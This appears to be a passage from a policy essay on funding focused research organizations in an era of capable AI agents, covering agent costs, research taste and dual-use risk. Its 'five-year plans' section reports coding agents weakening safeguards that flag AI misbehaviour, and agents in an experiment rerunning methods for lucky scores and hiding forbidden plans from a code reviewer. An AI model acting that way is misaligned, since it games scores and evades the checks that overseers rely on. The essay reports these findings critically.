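Someone still has to combine the pieces. If an agent succeeds on 46% of tasks and each success is independent, it will finish five in a row without help only about 2% of the time. Agents also did much better at some types of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Work on Lean's compiler is probably closer to the second type, because both need fast, reliable code in a large existing system.

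Agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, a mid-range FRO with 20 staff would spend $12 million on agents over 250 working days, twice its total annual budget of about $6 million. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so an FRO would find it hard to match its use of agents without donated access. Proposals for new FROs need to budget much more for AI than the Great Refactor's $5 million over five years.

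### Finding answers and choosing questions

An August 2026 experiment at Anthropic shows where agents already do better than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) gave teams of five Claude agents one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy, where a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The agent then posted the result for the other four to build on. A separate benchmark that the agents never saw tested whether the improvement was real.

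The leading methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed ideas on seven of the ten, and the agents beat the best human idea on each after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the cost of training models, so running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost around $130. They paid the researchers $150 an hour. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%.

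The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, but the outcome fits an earlier result. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine agents that, for about $18,000, improved on a human-tuned method until they scored 0.97, on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers.

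In the August experiment, people chose the benchmarks and checked them by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Agents also need a benchmark for a failure before they can work on it, so a shared set of carefully checked tests now determines which failures they can address, as well as helping people compare models. This strengthens the case for an FRO that builds evaluation tools. Checking tests is slow and earns little academic credit, so it suits an FRO.

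Agents are worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced safety researchers score research proposals, then asked models to choose the better one in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That may be fair, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals.

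Other tests of judgement give mixed results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and measured how well they designed a series of experiments to solve it. The best model matched the top human expert with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse at matching specific approaches. This comparison penalizes good ideas that nobody published, so it is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems.

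These results suggest that agents are already very good at pursuing a goal that someone has set and can score, but less reliable at choosing the goal. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects the same difficulty. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes automation arriving through many small improvements and suggests that tasks needing research taste may hold it back.

For FROs, this means a clear description of the product now matters more, because agents can do much of the work once they have one, and the need for a large, long-term engineering team matters less. A specification project that would have needed 40 people in 2025 might now need 15, most of them working out what the software should do and whether its maintainers will accept the result.

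### Are five-year plans obsolete?

There is a good argument against founding a five-year organization in 2026. ARIA's planned non-profit would have been out of date before it finished hiring, and Lean FRO no longer plans more than six months ahead. Sherburn estimates that since December 2025 the best models have doubled their advantage in designing experiments about every three months. Founding an FRO is also slow. If a process as long as the British residency started now, its FROs would launch in March 2028 and close in 2033. Irving thinks the most likely date for superintelligence is around 2028 or 2029.

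The opposing view is that shared tools and trusted checks become more valuable as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that securing and monitoring AI systems will matter much more if they can build their own successors. Events in 2026 support this. Mathematicians can't read all the proofs AI produces, so they depend on Lean to check them. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

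In the Anthropic experiment, Chen and colleagues also found agents cheating, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. Hidden tests and several layers of checking kept the cheats out of the reported results, where lucky scores would otherwise have looked like progress.

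The weakness in this view is that AI can build checks too. Anthropic released Petri itself, and AI models found the faults in Lean's kernel. If agents can write a good checker in a week, donors don't need to pay a team for five years. Even then, a company that builds the only test of its own models can choose what the test covers, and outsiders have to trust that the test is fair. An independent organization is useful here mainly because it has no stake in the result, and because somebody there will still answer a bug report two years later.

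The two views mostly concern different things. A detailed plan made in 2026 will be wrong by 2028, but a goal such as "any mathematician can check any AI-written proof" will still be worth pursuing. New FROs should therefore keep the goal fixed, plan the work a few months at a time, and release something useful in the first year. Donors should pay in stages and stop if an AI company produces the same thing. Sam Rodriques told the Federation of American Scientists that a mission lasting three years would be fine, and so would one that needed three separate projects. For specifications and evaluation tools, three years followed by a modest permanent fund now looks better than closing after five years. Hardware projects still need five years, because AI agents can't speed up manufacturing and physical attacks much.

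Funding existing teams also makes sense. Lean FRO can start a new project in weeks, and a small group already working on ARIA's toolkit could grow into an organization much sooner than new founders could build one.

### Could public tools speed up AI?

Anything that helps people check AI may also help companies make it more capable. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from people who promote FROs. Marblestone and Gamick argue for Lean FRO partly by citing its help to the Google DeepMind and Harmonic AI systems that won mathematics medals. Marblestone also told the Federation of American Scientists that FRO software helped create an AI-for-mathematics industry that now includes companies worth more than $1 billion.

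Other tools could have the same effect. A few hundred software libraries with exact specifications and automatic checks would be good exercises for training coding models. The method that let Claude's agents reduce deception could also raise a model's score on a test of hacking or chip design.

Supporters often answer that AI companies would manage without public tools, as two did when they reached Olympiad gold without Lean. This is hard to reconcile with the usual case for FROs, that nobody else would have built the tool. If Lean FRO made a large difference to mathematics, it probably also made some difference to AI companies that use Lean.

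The public version of Lean helped mathematicians and academic engineers more than it helped AI companies, because the companies could have paid for private versions and the others could not. The same reasoning applies more strongly to safety tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Companies already have many ways to measure whether a model writes better code, so one more adds little, but a good test for a failure that nobody could measure before might let agents start fixing it.

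The strength of this reply depends on the project. Hardware for verifying AI use does almost nothing to make models more capable, and evaluation tools help mainly with checking. Proof assistants and specifications help with both capabilities and checking, so the reply works for them only because companies could produce substitutes themselves. A map of the cortex is the hardest to defend, since it might suggest new ways for machines to learn and AI companies can't easily produce one themselves.

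Convergent considers such risks, but it hasn't published which proposals it ruled out or what standard it used, so outsiders can't tell whether Lean or E11 would have passed the same review. If it published a short account of each decision, without the dangerous details, other funders could apply the same standard.

Teams can also limit what they release. Sherburn keeps the TasteVal tasks private so that nobody can train on them, and Baig and colleagues share TASTE with safety researchers on request. An evaluation FRO could do the same with part of its collection. A restricted tool reaches fewer people, though, and somebody has to decide who gets access. It is too late to restrict Lean, which is already on thousands of computers, but E11 could still hold back any map of the cortex.
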